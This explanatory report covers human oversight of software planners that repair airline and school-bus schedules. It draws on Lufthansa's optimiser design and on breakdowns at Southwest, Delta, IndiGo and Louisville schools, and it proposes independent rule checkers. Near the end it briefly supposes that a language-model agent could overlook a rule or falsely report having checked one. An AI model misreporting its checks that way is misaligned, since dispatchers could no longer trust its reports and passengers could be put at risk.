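# Overseeing AI planners whose schedules humans cannot check

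## How schedules are repaired in a disruption, and why people cannot check the result

Airlines, railways and delivery companies set their schedules well in advance, then spend much of each working day repairing them. When fog closes a runway or a driver calls in sick, somebody has to decide which services to delay, which to cancel, and which staff and vehicles will cover the rest. This same-day repair work is usually called disruption recovery. At some companies, the first draft now comes from a planner, which is software that proposes a schedule or a repair to one. Its proposal may change a hundred things at once, and someone may have to accept or reject it within minutes. The person responsible for the result usually cannot go through the proposal and confirm that it is right.

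### Who decides what

An airline runs its day from an operations control centre, where staff follow every flight and decide what to do when something goes wrong. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes a centre with three departments at Swiss International Air Lines (SWISS), a Lufthansa subsidiary. The aircraft desk decides which aeroplane flies which flight. It works with rotations, the sequences of flights assigned to each aircraft. The crew desk finds pilots and cabin staff who are qualified, in the right city and still within their permitted hours, and the passenger desk rebooks people whose journeys have been disrupted.

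The desks traditionally work one after another. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) says they commonly deal with aircraft first, then crew, then passengers, and adds that time pressure pushes staff towards the first workable answer they find. The aircraft desk can therefore settle on a swap that leaves the crew desk with no good options. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) compared an algorithm that considers crews while it reassigns aircraft with two that repair the aircraft first and then pass the delays on to the crews. It found a benefit from considering both together.

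"Dispatcher" here means anyone in an operations centre who must accept, change or refuse a planner's schedule, whatever their job title. The United States also has a narrower role, the licensed flight dispatcher, who shares legal responsibility for a flight with its captain. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility for operational control* (Federal Aviation Administration, 2014), makes the two "jointly responsible" for planning a flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight's progress, and must cancel or redispatch it if either of them believes it cannot operate safely as planned. A legal interpretation by the Federal Aviation Administration (2010) confirmed that the same sharing applies to "flag" operations, broadly the scheduled international ones.

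A companion rule, section 121.663, covers the dispatch release, the document that authorizes a flight. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, current to July 2026, the captain and dispatcher may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch.

Both rules apply to individual flights. A licensed flight dispatcher can refuse a flight that the planner has kept in the schedule, but neither rule requires anyone to sign the repaired schedule as a whole. The airline is responsible for operational control at that level.

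### One late aircraft

Suppose an aircraft due at its hub at 13:00 lands 90 minutes late, at 14:30. It needs 50 minutes on the ground while passengers leave, crews clean and refuel it, and the next passengers board, so its next flight, planned for 14:00, cannot depart before 15:20. That flight will be at least 80 minutes late, rather than 90, because the original plan included ten minutes of buffer, which is spare time, aircraft or staff left in a schedule to absorb disruptions.

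A fresh crew is waiting to fly that aircraft out and back. They were due home at 18:50 but would now land at 20:10. If their permitted duty ends at 20:00, the return flight would exceed the limit by ten minutes. Real limits are more complicated, depending on factors such as when the duty began and how many flights it contains.

Some of the passengers who landed at 14:30 have missed their connections, and the number depends on who they are. Davies and colleagues point out that a traveller who must queue for immigration needs longer between flights than one who stays on the same side of the border, and that the time needed also depends on the traveller's passport. A dispatcher could hold an onward flight for these people, but then a second aircraft would start its rotation late.

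The dispatcher could instead put a spare aircraft on the 14:00 departure. If it is a different type, the pilots may not be qualified to fly it and the cabin may need a different number of attendants. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery*, published in October 2026, describes a similar case in which crew control checks the new assignment, flight dispatch assesses the flight with the replacement aircraft in current conditions, and ground teams need the new details. If the crew cannot take the assignment, the airline has to reconsider which aircraft to use. If the weather changes during the checks, the checks start again.

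### Feasible, optimal, and the size of the search

A constraint is a rule that a schedule must obey, such as the 50 minutes on the ground or the 20:00 duty limit. A schedule is feasible if it breaks none of the constraints given to the planner. In the example, flying both legs late with the same crew is infeasible, while cancelling both is feasible but expensive. The objective is a cost to be minimized or a score to be maximized. At SWISS it includes fuel, passenger compensation and an estimate of the bookings the airline will lose from inconvenienced passengers. The optimal schedule is the feasible one with the best objective value.

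A schedule is feasible or optimal only relative to the information the planner received. A feasible schedule can still be impossible to fly if someone left out a constraint or a recorded fact is wrong, and an optimal one can be unwise if the costs are wrong.

Finding the best schedule is hard because each added flight multiplies the number of possible schedules. If each of 30 flights can depart on time, depart late, use another aircraft, or be cancelled, there are 4^30 combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would take about 36 years. Large US airlines operate more than 2,500 flights a day, with far more than four options for each.

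Planners can rule out many combinations at once. In the example, the duty limit eliminates every combination in which that crew flies both legs late, and good algorithms find many such shortcuts. A computer can also quickly test one finished schedule against written rules. But even with the shortcuts, showing that no better schedule exists is a much larger task, because it requires reasoning about all the others.

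### Which kinds of planner airlines use

An optimiser is a planner that searches for the lowest-cost schedule that satisfies a stated set of rules. SWISS runs one every day. CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist*, a news item of July 2026, quotes Evan Edwards of GE Aerospace as saying that three major US airlines use the company's network recovery solver after large disruptions, including mass cancellations. His statement is specific, but it is a vendor's claim made at a conference. In a takeover announcement carried by Airways Magazine, the aviation IT company SITA said that more than 90 airlines use the Flightscape software daily. Flightscape also covers flight planning, crew management and in-flight services, so the figure does not show how many airlines let an optimiser rebuild their schedules.

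In late 2025, Rodrigues and colleagues judged that adoption in control centres was still limited. They attributed this to incompatible IT systems, the difficulty of solving the whole problem in real time, and the need to keep people involved in the decision.

In two recent studies, models trained on past cases narrow the options for an optimiser, which still produces the final schedule. In *Large-Scale Airline Recovery using Mixed-Integer Optimization and Supervised Learning*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Hizir trained models on solutions to historical disruptions and turned the learned patterns into extra constraints, leaving the optimiser fewer options to search. Users can choose how many options to cut, depending on the time available. On real schedules from major US airlines, the method produced better repairs than the benchmark methods. In *A machine learning approach for solution space reduction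 in aircraft disruption recovery*, Rashedi, Sankey and colleagues (2025) argue that exact methods are too slow for operational use and prune the aircraft problem in a similar way. Neither study establishes that an airline relies on its method. Because the optimiser never evaluates the options a learned model has removed, any proof of quality it produces covers only the options that remain.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It can take a request in ordinary words, call other software and act on the results. There is little evidence of the use of such agents in operations. Ryan (2026) reports in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* that the flight-software company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced agents in October 2026 whose first jobs will be crew scheduling and disruption management. A product announcement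 does not show how the agents perform in a control centre. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes assistants for actual flight operations as "being proposed". In public transport, *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) found mostly language interfaces to static timetable data, and no measurements of their effect on live alerts. CAPA's *AI*, an industry analysis from October 2026, lists the difficulty of validating decisions among the obstacles to wider use.

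Air traffic management has moved faster. In November 2026 the FAA extended SMART, an AI-supported tool, to all 22 of its en route control centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). SMART combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend changes to traffic. FAA specialists pass the recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. More than two dozen lawmakers had asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. SMART is only a related case, because it manages airspace and does not rebuild an airline's rotations or crew assignments. Nearly all the documented operating experience with repairing schedules concerns optimisers, so any lessons for agents have to be inferred.

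### How the Lufthansa system builds a repair

In 2019, Lufthansa and Google began work on what became the Operations Decision Support Suite, which contains two optimisers. The IrrOptimizer (from "irregular operations") repairs today's disruption. The Schedule Optimizer reassigns aircraft over the coming days and can run overnight. The division reflects a judgement by Davies and colleagues that during a disruption an acceptable plan now is worth more than an optimal one in several hours, and that the airline can fix the remaining inefficiencies later.

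The IrrOptimizer goes through roughly these steps.

1. It starts from a list of candidates for each flight. A candidate is a possible pair of departure and arrival times with an aircraft type and, where it matters, the flight that the same aircraft must have flown just before. Every future flight can also be cancelled. This guarantees that some feasible plan always exists, if only the absurd one of cancelling everything, and it helps users spot the flights whose data are inconsistent.
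2. Three solvers, one for each department, propose partial plans. The aircraft solver assigns individual aircraft, allowing for ground time and maintenance. The passenger solver finds a route for each booking. The crew solver takes the earliest flight that breaks a crew rule, repairs the trips around it, and moves on to the next.
3. A coordinating program chooses one partial plan from each solver so that all three rely on the same candidates, no cabin is overfull, and the total cost is as low as possible.
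4. The coordinator puts a price on each candidate and sends the prices back, and the solvers look for new partial plans in the light of them.

The third step has a compact mathematical form. Let y_pj equal 1 if the coordinator picks partial plan j from solver p, and let c_pj be that plan's cost. Let u_pjc equal 1 if the plan uses candidate c, and z_c equal 1 if the repaired schedule uses it. The coordinator then minimises

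Σ_p Σ_j c_pj · y_pj

subject to

Σ_j y_pj = 1 for every solver p,
Σ_j u_pjc · y_pj = z_c for every solver p and candidate c,

together with a limit on the seats in each cabin. The first condition picks exactly one plan per solver. The second forces agreement, since z_c is the same number for aircraft, passengers and crew.

The prices make the aircraft and crew plans more likely to agree. Suppose the best aircraft plans have a flight leaving at 15:20, but every crew plan so far has it leaving at 16:00, so the coordinator cannot combine them. New prices can make the 15:20 candidate score better in the crew solver, which then searches for a legal crew plan that includes it. Passenger costs make up most of the total cost. Crew changes add almost nothing to it, but crew rules strongly affect whether a plan is feasible.

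To save time, the search begins with a small set of candidates close to the original schedule or to the best repair so far. It adds more for flights that still have problems, and more for every flight when progress stalls. It would finish only once it had added every candidate and no solver could find a partial plan worth including. According to Davies and colleagues, the problem is so large that the search almost always reaches its time limit first. The dispatcher then receives the best plan found so far. Even a search that finished early would not prove the final schedule optimal, because that requires a further method that the team has not built.

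### Four reasons the plan resists checking

Such a plan is hard for a dispatcher to check because it is large, time is short, the quality of the alternatives is unknown, and the planner's data doesn't fully match actual conditions. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

The best figures on the size of schedule changes come from the Schedule Optimizer, so they describe the re-planning of coming days and not the repair of a live disruption. At SWISS, one controller working manually needed a full shift to prepare a plan for the next day, which changed at most 20 rotations. The software regularly changes over 100 rotations at a time across three days. Planning more days explains part of the difference, but the reviewer still has to read every change. At two minutes a rotation, 100 rotations would take three hours and twenty minutes. Reading them one at a time would also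 miss faults between rotations, such as a crew with too few minutes to walk from one aircraft to another.

Time is a problem even for a small plan. Davies and colleagues give the example of rebooking passengers onto a flight that leaves in 30 minutes, where a decision that takes 45 minutes is useless. The computation and the dispatcher's review must both fit in the time available. Facts can also change during the review, which can result in a stale plan, one computed from facts that are out of date by the time it is issued. A dispatcher may have an evening to review a hundred changes for the day after tomorrow, but almost no time to review five changes for the next half hour.

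A dispatcher with unlimited time could confirm that a plan obeys the rules and still not know whether a much better one was available. Optimisers can sometimes report an optimality gap, which is how far a schedule's cost is above a proven lower bound for all schedules, as a share of that cost. If a repair costs €400,000 and the lower bound is €360,000, the gap is 10%, so the repair might be the best possible or might cost up to €40,000 more than necessary. The gap covers only the costs in the objective, some of which SWISS set by hand in consultation with its controllers.

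Experience is an uncertain guide to whether a repaired schedule is good. Shortly before the disruption solver's launch, a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance, and a project member suggested comparing the software's plan with that of a controller who had more than ten years in the job. The software's plan was estimated to cost over $200,000 less. The difference is striking, but this is a single case, and the estimate assumes that every passenger claims full compensation. The estimate also came from the suite's own costing tool. Davies and colleagues call that tool well calibrated, but a dispatcher on shift would have had no independent way to confirm it.

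The last difficulty is that the records behind a schedule can be wrong. Lufthansa's airlines keep crew records, maintenance plans and bookings in separate databases, which can contradict each other. For example, one may show that an aircraft took off halfway through maintenance recorded in another. Either the mechanics finished early or someone cancelled the work, in which case the aircraft still needs it. About 20 developers spent four years preparing the data and working on the screens that staff use to reconcile them, while five people built the solvers. Users still change proposed plans to account for information the system does not yet hold. A dispatcher who checks a plan against the same databases will repeat their errors, however slow and careful the check is. Information from another source helps, such as a call to the hangar or the crew, but in a large disruption these calls can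 pile up faster than staff can answer them, as happened at Southwest Airlines in December 2022.

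## What investigators found when scheduling broke down

Southwest cancelled about 16,700 flights in late December 2022 and stranded roughly two million passengers. Murray (2023), president of the airline's pilots' union, gave those figures to a US Senate hearing in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the company's account in written testimony of the same title. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since the union had complained about the crew systems for years and the company faced angry senators and hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds and reimbursements. But they describe much the same chain of events, and the points they agree on are the most reliable part of the record.

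### Southwest, day by day

Southwest repaired its schedule with two separate planners. Dispatchers used the Baker, an in-house optimiser that reroutes aircraft and passengers after delays and cancellations. Crew schedulers used a GE Aerospace product that staff called SkySolver. According to Murray, the Baker took little account of crews, while SkySolver assigned pilots and flight attendants independently, and its assignments could conflict with the Baker's plan. Murray describes no coordinating program like the one in Lufthansa's system, so staff presumably had to reconcile the outputs.

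On Tuesday 20 December, managers told the union that Chicago Midway might close completely and that Denver would lose some flights. They thought they had plenty of time to process the cancellations. Watterson says the airline cancelled flights in advance, as it usually does before a big storm, to reduce activity to an hourly rate it knew it could handle.

The weather was worse than the forecast that plan was based on. On Wednesday night the temperature in Denver was −8°F (−22°C), with gusts of 32 knots and visibility of a quarter of a mile. The cold affected jet bridge hydraulics and the fuel in ground vehicles, and de-icing equipment was a bottleneck. Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver from Wednesday evening to Friday morning, and at Midway from midday Thursday to the end of Friday.

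Denver and Midway are Southwest's two largest stations and two of its eleven crew bases. A quarter of its flight crews are based there, so the local problem spread across the country. A Southwest crew generally works a three-day sequence of flights. If the airline cancels the first flight and the crew cannot catch up, every later flight in the sequence needs a new crew, including flights between cities the storm never reached.

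On Thursday, Southwest began making more close-in cancellations, which come so near departure that the airline has already committed a crew and an aircraft to the flight. Southwest normally canceled flights in batches well ahead of time, which gave schedulers one large problem with settled facts, but now the facts kept changing. Murray says schedulers had already built plans for the next day, allowing for duty limits and rest, and had to start over.

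A made-up example shows why late cancellations do much more harm than early ones. At 14:00 a scheduler needs pilots for a 19:00 departure from Phoenix, and the software finds a crew due there from Denver at 18:00. At 15:30 the airline cancels the flight from Denver, so the plan now relies on a crew that will not arrive. Someone has to record the cancellation, find out where the crew is and run the search again, and another cancellation during that search could make the new plan unusable too.

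SkySolver handled this badly. Murray writes that it "was never designed to look back", and quotes an interview in which Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, similarly said that the technology had to solve problems "that were already in the past". Neither explains the mechanism in detail, but they probably mean that the software could plan forward from a correct picture of where crews were, but could not rebuild that picture once it was out of date. Watterson's Senate testimony that the software needed an added function for dealing with a large backlog of broken crew sequences fits this reading.

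By Friday the Baker was producing a recovery plan that did not match the available crews. In a memo that day, a vice president cited sick calls, fatigue and low take-up of overtime. But a general shortage of pilots seems very unlikely, because by Murray's figures between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were "deadheading", or travelling as passengers to reach an assignment. The airline had plenty of pilots on duty but could not get them to the right aircraft.

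Watterson said that on Saturday 24 December a weather event became a "Crew Scheduling event". Schedulers could not keep up with the changes, and records of individual crew assignments fell out of date, so the software could not find crews for flights that needed them. Schedulers had to track people by hand, largely over the telephone, and pilots spent hours on hold. The hotel-booking system could not handle so many late changes either, and crews without rooms struggled to get the rest they needed before flying again. That left more flights without crews, which led to more reassignments and more calls. Crew Scheduling eventually told dispatchers that it could take no more enquiries.

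On Monday 26 December, Southwest stopped trying to repair the schedule and decided to shrink it. That night Watterson told staff that aircraft were available but that the technology could not match crews to them, and schedulers were doing it with pencil and paper. The airline cut two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December according to Watterson, or more than half according to Murray, and used the lighter schedule to move crews and aircraft back to where they were needed. Over the whole episode, the union counted 517 flights without passengers, many on routes where Southwest had cancelled its regular flights.

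The reset was crude, but it returned Southwest to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. Murray says the airline cancelled whatever flights it considered uncrewed, although very few of them lacked a captain and first officer at the time. Each of these cancellations broke up another crew's sequence. If he is right, bad information about crews made the reset more disruptive than it had to be.

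### Was it the weather or the technology?

Jordan insisted that the breakdown "wasn't a technology event". He called it a weather event that turned into a problem of routing crews and aircraft, which pushed the technology past the point where it could help. Watterson gave a similar account in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript of the hearing (2023). He conceded that the crew software "fell down, so to speak", and said a fix would go live the next day. But he named weak winter operations as the root cause and said most of the airline's effort would go into improving them.

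Watterson also blamed the run of last-minute cancellations on deteriorating communication between the central control room, the airports and Crew Scheduling. Southwest's later report, prepared with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, cited communication gaps, a lack of de-icing equipment and manual rescheduling that "could not keep pace", according to CIO Dive (2023).

Murray names three main causes: poor preparation for the storm, outdated crew processes and systems, and leaders who had grown used to ignoring warnings. He also says other airlines used the same GE Aerospace product during the storm without trouble, though he is the only source for that claim. If he is right, the problem was less the product than how Southwest connected it to its other systems and kept its data current.

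The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it. An earlier breakdown helps separate the explanations. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida set off more than 2,200 cancellations at Southwest over a holiday weekend, at a cost of $75 million. De-icing played no part. Murray blames the crew-scheduling process. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) also describes a major problem with the crew-scheduling system that weekend, but adds that the airline was acutely short of crews at the time. More de-icing trucks would probably have made the December 2022 disruption smaller, but they would not have fixed the airline's difficulty in putting crews back together after a large shock.

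Southwest's managers knew of that difficulty. Brendan Conlon, the vice president in charge of crew scheduling, told staff in a message on 27 December that the company had been "long aware of the limitations of our current tools", according to The Air Current. Southwest had spent 2022 exploring replacements. It estimated that the breakdown cost it about $825 million, roughly half of that in lost revenue.

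### The same bottleneck at Delta

Delta Air Lines had a similar backlog in July 2024, for a different reason. On Friday 19 July, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security-software company, disabled Windows computers at many organisations, and Delta paused its flights. Two days later, Bastian wrote in *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* that the airline and its regional partners had cancelled more than 3,500 flights through Saturday. He said the outage had affected one of Delta's crew-tracking tools, which could not effectively process the "unprecedented number of changes" that followed. Aircraft were already more than 90% full, so there were few spare seats for passengers whose flights had been cancelled.

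Delta's disruption outgrew the outage that caused it. Delta cancelled 32% of its flights on Friday, 36% on Sunday and, by Monday afternoon, 22% of that day's flights, according to CIO Dive. CBS News (2024) put the running total on Monday at more than 4,500, over twice as many as Delta had cancelled in all of 2024 before the outage. Fortune (2024) reported that United Airlines, the next worst affected, had cancelled nearly 1,500 flights since the outage began but only 17 of Monday's by late morning. Delta's flights were fully back to normal on Thursday 25 July, which Webster (2024) notes was four full days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered.

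United suffered the same outage, so the outage itself cannot explain why Delta took so much longer to recover. The crew-tracking tool is the obvious possible cause, but Bastian also says Delta runs a significant number of its applications on Windows, so it may have had more to restore. Bastian does not say whether the tool was slow because the outage had damaged it or because it was not built to handle so many changes. His statement is also Delta's own explanation of its failure, written before the failure was over. Still, it matches Southwest's experience on the central point, that an airline can have its computers running again and still be unable to work out which crew should fly which aircraft.

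### IndiGo and the cost of a tight schedule

The schedule of IndiGo, India's largest airline, broke down in December 2025 without a blizzard or a computer outage. India had been tightening limits on pilots' duty hours to reduce fatigue, with phases starting on 1 July and 1 November 2025. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, Naidu (2025), the civil aviation minister, told parliament that the airline had promised full compliance and had confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule. IndiGo operated only 706 flights on 5 December, but a few days later it was back above 1,800 a day.

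From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 people, according to News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service. Totals for longer periods are less certain. Patel (2025), in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*, counts over 4,200 cancellations between 1 and 9 December, while Tripathi (2025) gives more than 5,000 within six days. The three-day figures are the safest to use because they come from the official inquiry.

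The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), gave that inquiry to a four-member committee. Business Today (2026) reports that the primary causes the committee listed included "over-optimisation of operations", inadequate preparation for the new rules, deficient software support and weaknesses in management. The committee found that IndiGo had not kept adequate buffers while moving to the new limits. The DGCA fined the airline in January 2026.

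"Over-optimisation" can happen when the objective leaves out the value of spare capacity. If the objective includes the cost of standby pilots but not the value of the flights they might save, an optimiser will remove as many standby pilots as the constraints allow.

A rule change can turn a workable schedule into a fragile one. Suppose an airline has 100 pilots and needs 92 of them for the day's flying, which leaves eight on standby. New rest rules then mean that each pilot can cover 8% less work. The same flying now takes 92 ÷ 0.92 = 100 pilots, and nobody is on standby. Every flight still has a legal crew, so a dispatcher who checked the schedule line by line against the duty rules would find nothing wrong. But the first pilot to call in sick would cause a cancellation, and the crew of the cancelled flight might then be in the wrong city for their next one.

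Tripathi reports that another review found IndiGo had employed 891 more pilots in November than global standards require, and concludes that scheduling failures were more likely to blame than a shortage of pilots. This fits the minister's phrase, "internal rostering disruptions", but the headcount does not prove it, because it does not show how many pilots could legally fly a particular flight under India's new limits.

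Comparisons with rival airlines also suggest a cause specific to IndiGo. Naidu said all the others were operating smoothly. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* adds that SpiceJet, which faced the same rule change, added 100 flights to carry IndiGo's stranded passengers. SpiceJet is much smaller, though, and had far fewer rosters to rebuild.

The published findings on IndiGo contain much less about software. The committee's report was confidential when it reached the head of the DGCA in late December 2025. The following month, the regulator released a press note of findings, which also disclosed an internal inquiry into the DGCA itself (The Wire, 2026). Infrastructure Today's *DGCA Fines IndiGo ₹222 Million, Warns Management Over December Flight Disruptions* quotes the committee's wording on technology, "deficiencies in system software support". The phrase doesn't identify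 a planner, and it could mean that the software produced poor rosters, that it lacked the new rules, or that staff could not get changes through it quickly enough. The published findings therefore do not show that an algorithm grounded the airline.

### Louisville's untested bus routes

The public schools of Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, had too few bus drivers. The district hired AlphaRoute, a company that sells routing algorithms, to redesign school start times and bus routes so that fewer drivers could do the work. AlphaRoute was planning months ahead rather than recovering from a same-day disruption, but its plan had more than 33,000 stops and was just as hard to check. The new routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of school. Blad (2023) reports in *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* that the last child got home at 10 p.m.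 that day and that the district cancelled six days of classes.

The district then paid for an outside audit. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* draws on 101 interviews, a survey of principals and satellite tracking data from the buses. It gives a far more detailed public account than exists for any of the three airlines. Where tracking data existed, 68% of morning arrivals came after the school bell. Most buses made three runs each morning, for schools starting at about 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, so any delay on one run carried over to the next. Buses were late for 45% of arrivals at the 7:40 schools, 74% at the 8:40 schools and 82% at the 9:40 schools. Some of the recorded late arrivals may be false readings, because the district had not set up the tracking zones around its schools properly, but Prismatic doubts that this explains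 all of them.

Part of the trouble came from the numbers used in the plan. AlphaRoute had asked the district how long a bus needs at each stop. The district answered "60?" seconds, plus "10?" for each child. AlphaRoute's later notes on the same document list 30 seconds, plus 5 for each child. For a run of 15 stops with four children at each, the district's figures give 25 minutes of time at stops and AlphaRoute's give 12½. If the district was right, a bus doing three such runs in a row with no slack would finish more than 37 minutes behind schedule. The question marks suggest that the district was guessing too. AlphaRoute also noted that buses could reach school 5 minutes before the bell, where the district had suggested 15 to 20. This removed a buffer that might have absorbed some of the error. Prismatic judged that changes like these made it easier to plan with fewer buses and probably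 harder to complete the routes on time.

The planners did not know how many children would be on the buses either. They worked from the number of students entitled to a seat, about 62,700. When Prismatic added up drivers' counts from December 2023, it got about 51,100. There were no spare buses, and better figures could have freed some for use elsewhere. Staff had expected since November 2022 to start the year with roughly 550 drivers, but the plan that arrived in July needed 567 buses.

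Nobody tested the plan as a whole before it took effect. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent the district a list of proposed start times, with charts of how many buses would be on the road through the day. This material did not show how many students would have longer rides, how much time the plan allowed for loading, or how long each driver's day would be. The final routes arrived on 17 July, 23 days before school opened, without summary figures that managers could use to judge their quality. District staff said they had no time to check every route. They had also sent AlphaRoute stop changes for about 17,000 students, and did not fully check that the plan included them.

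People who could have spotted the problems saw the plan late or were not listened to. The head of the transportation department had asked months earlier to join the planning team, but the district refused. Of the principals who answered the survey, 77% said they had serious concerns when they first saw their routes. When one school pointed out that some buses would not arrive until more than an hour after classes ended, central office staff in effect told it to wait and see what happened on the first day. Several days before opening, district leaders had a forecast that buses would run 20 to 30 minutes late at more than 70 schools, but they went ahead.

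AlphaRoute disputes much of this. According to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*, the company blamed district staff for adding about 5,000 stops after it delivered the plan, without properly adjusting the timings. Prismatic replies that many of those stops repaired gaps in the original plan. It estimates that the largest group, 3,000 stops, was for about 1,500 students who had kept their places at their old schools and whom the plan had missed. With Prismatic's estimates for the other gaps, the total comes to almost exactly 5,000. But neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say precisely why staff had added each stop.

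John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that it was "100% untrue" that the plan had overlooked two schools. He said fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop, and that the company had delivered its intended final routes in early May, before the district asked for a new version using data that arrived in mid-June. Emails obtained by the broadcaster confirm that a district manager sent data for a "Final Scenario" on 13 June. In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), Prismatic's founder says the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so that staff could look at where the stops were. AlphaRoute says Prismatic is a competitor, which Prismatic denies.

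An outsider cannot settle who caused the delay or how many stops were missing. But in the final weeks, staff changed thousands of stops in a plan whose later runs depended on earlier ones, and they had no quick way to recalculate the whole plan. This is compatible with both accounts, and it matters more to anyone running a planner than the disputed questions do. Prismatic found coordinators doing much of the work by hand, sometimes estimating the extra minutes with Google Maps or Waze. Even if AlphaRoute delivered a sound plan, drivers on 9 August followed a different one that no one had checked.

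### What carries over to newer AI

None of these cases is known to involve a language-model agent or any other recent kind of AI. Southwest used conventional optimisers for planning, and Delta's problem was with a crew-tracking tool. AlphaRoute says that artificial intelligence "has not once been a part" of its work in Louisville, despite early news reports that AI had drawn up the routes. IndiGo's software has not been identified.

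Some lessons probably still apply to AI agents, because they concern the data and staffing around the planner. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one. An agent given a crew list twelve hours out of date will assign crews who are somewhere else, just as an optimiser would, and a schedule without standby pilots is fragile whatever produced it.

A working optimiser is designed to return only schedules that meet its constraints, but a language-model agent might overlook a rule or wrongly report that it had checked one. No case here shows how often that would happen or whether dispatchers would notice. An agent might also have helped Southwest, for instance by taking thousands of calls from stranded crews and updating their records, but nobody has tested that in a breakdown of this size. The cases cannot supply a failure rate for any kind of planner, because they are all days when scheduling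 broke down. Watterson says Southwest's technology regularly produced new aircraft plans during more routine disruptions, but those are missing from the cases because they do not lead to Senate hearings.

### Types of failure and their earliest signs

The table sorts the causes by type, although most breakdowns involved more than one. The last column gives the earliest sign a dispatcher or someone in an equivalent job could have seen. Staff in Louisville definitely had the warning in front of them. The airlines' signs are inferred from the order of events, and some would have been visible only if somebody had been keeping count.

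| Type of failure | Clearest case | Earliest visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Split planners:** separate programs repair aircraft and crews, and nothing forces their plans to agree | Southwest | The aircraft plan keeps flights for which the crew tool has found no crew. Comparing the two outputs would have shown this by Friday 23 December, three days before the airline decided to cut its schedule. |
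| **Stale data:** the planner works from records that no longer match events | Southwest | Schedulers throw away finished crew plans because flights in them no longer exist, as they did on Thursday 22 December. Soon afterwards, crews call from cities where the records do not place them. |
| **Volume beyond design:** changes arrive faster than the software and staff can process them | Delta, Southwest | The number of unprocessed crew changes grows from one hour to the next. Delta's rising cancellations made the problem public only on the third day. |
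| **Missing buffers:** the schedule obeys every rule but has nothing in reserve | IndiGo | Rosters for the period after 1 November show few standby pilots who could still fly legally under the new limits. |
| **Untested plan:** the first full trial is the first day of operation | Louisville | Coordinators and principals report impossible timings in July. Days before opening, the district's own forecast shows late buses at more than 70 schools. |

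## Deciding what software can verify and what people must judge

The plans in these breakdowns had different faults, and no single check would have caught them all. Southwest's recovery plan counted on crews who were elsewhere, IndiGo's schedule left too little in reserve, and the Louisville routes allowed perhaps half the time that buses needed at their stops. Judging whether a plan is good means answering four separate questions, which different people or programs can answer.

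1. Are the inputs true? Software can find old records and records that contradict each other. Only someone in touch with the aircraft, the crew or the depot can confirm that a record matches the facts.
2. Does the plan obey the written rules? An independent checker can answer this for every line of the plan. It is a separate program that tests a finished schedule against the rules without relying on the planner that made it.
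3. Is the cost close to the lowest possible? The planner can sometimes supply a proven bound, and for some kinds of problem another program can verify the proof.
4. Are these the right rules and costs? People have to decide. Lawyers and crew representatives know what the rules mean, and managers must say what a missed connection is worth.

Managers should settle the rules and costs before any disruption, because there is no time to debate the cost of a missed connection 20 minutes before departure. When a plan arrives, software should check the data and whether the plan follows the rules, and send back any plan that fails. The dispatcher can then look at the cost gap, confirm the few facts the plan depends on most, and consider what the model leaves out.

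### Testing a finished schedule against the rules

Testing a schedule is much easier than finding one, because the program only has to examine one schedule. To check that every aircraft has at least 50 minutes on the ground between flights, a program sorts each aircraft's flights by time and subtracts each arrival time from the next departure time. For an airline with 2,500 flights a day, checking a day's schedule takes fewer than 2,500 subtractions. An extra flight adds one more subtraction but multiplies the number of schedules a planner has to consider. Crew rules take more work to check because some depend on weeks of past duty, but the program still only has to read each person's record.

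An independent checker compares the finished schedule with the recorded facts and the written rules, and lists every violation with the numbers behind it, such as a duty that ends at 20:10 against a limit of 20:00. It has to cover every constraint the planner uses. For the system that Rodrigues and colleagues built, these include the continuity of rotations, crew legality, maintenance windows and airport slots. The checker should also look for omissions. In Louisville, a short program that compared the enrolment list with the list of stops could have shown before August whether the plan had missed any students.

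The checker should read the schedule the airline is about to publish, not the planner's internal copy, because passing a schedule from one system to another can introduce errors.

Lufthansa's system usefully lets the airline replace the crew-rule checker. Davies and colleagues say the crew rules fill several books and vary between airlines, and even between groups of crew at one airline. The solver contains only the most basic rules, such as having enough people in each role. The airline writes the rest as a program in a language of its choice, converts it to a portable format, and sends it with each request. The solver runs this program on the crew trips it is considering. Some rules change every year or two, and the airline can update its program without changing the solver.

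The Schedule Optimizer, which re-plans the coming days, assigns aircraft to flights and then uses a crew checker to check whether a legal crew assignment exists. If none does, the optimizer adds a constraint that excludes that aircraft assignment and tries again.

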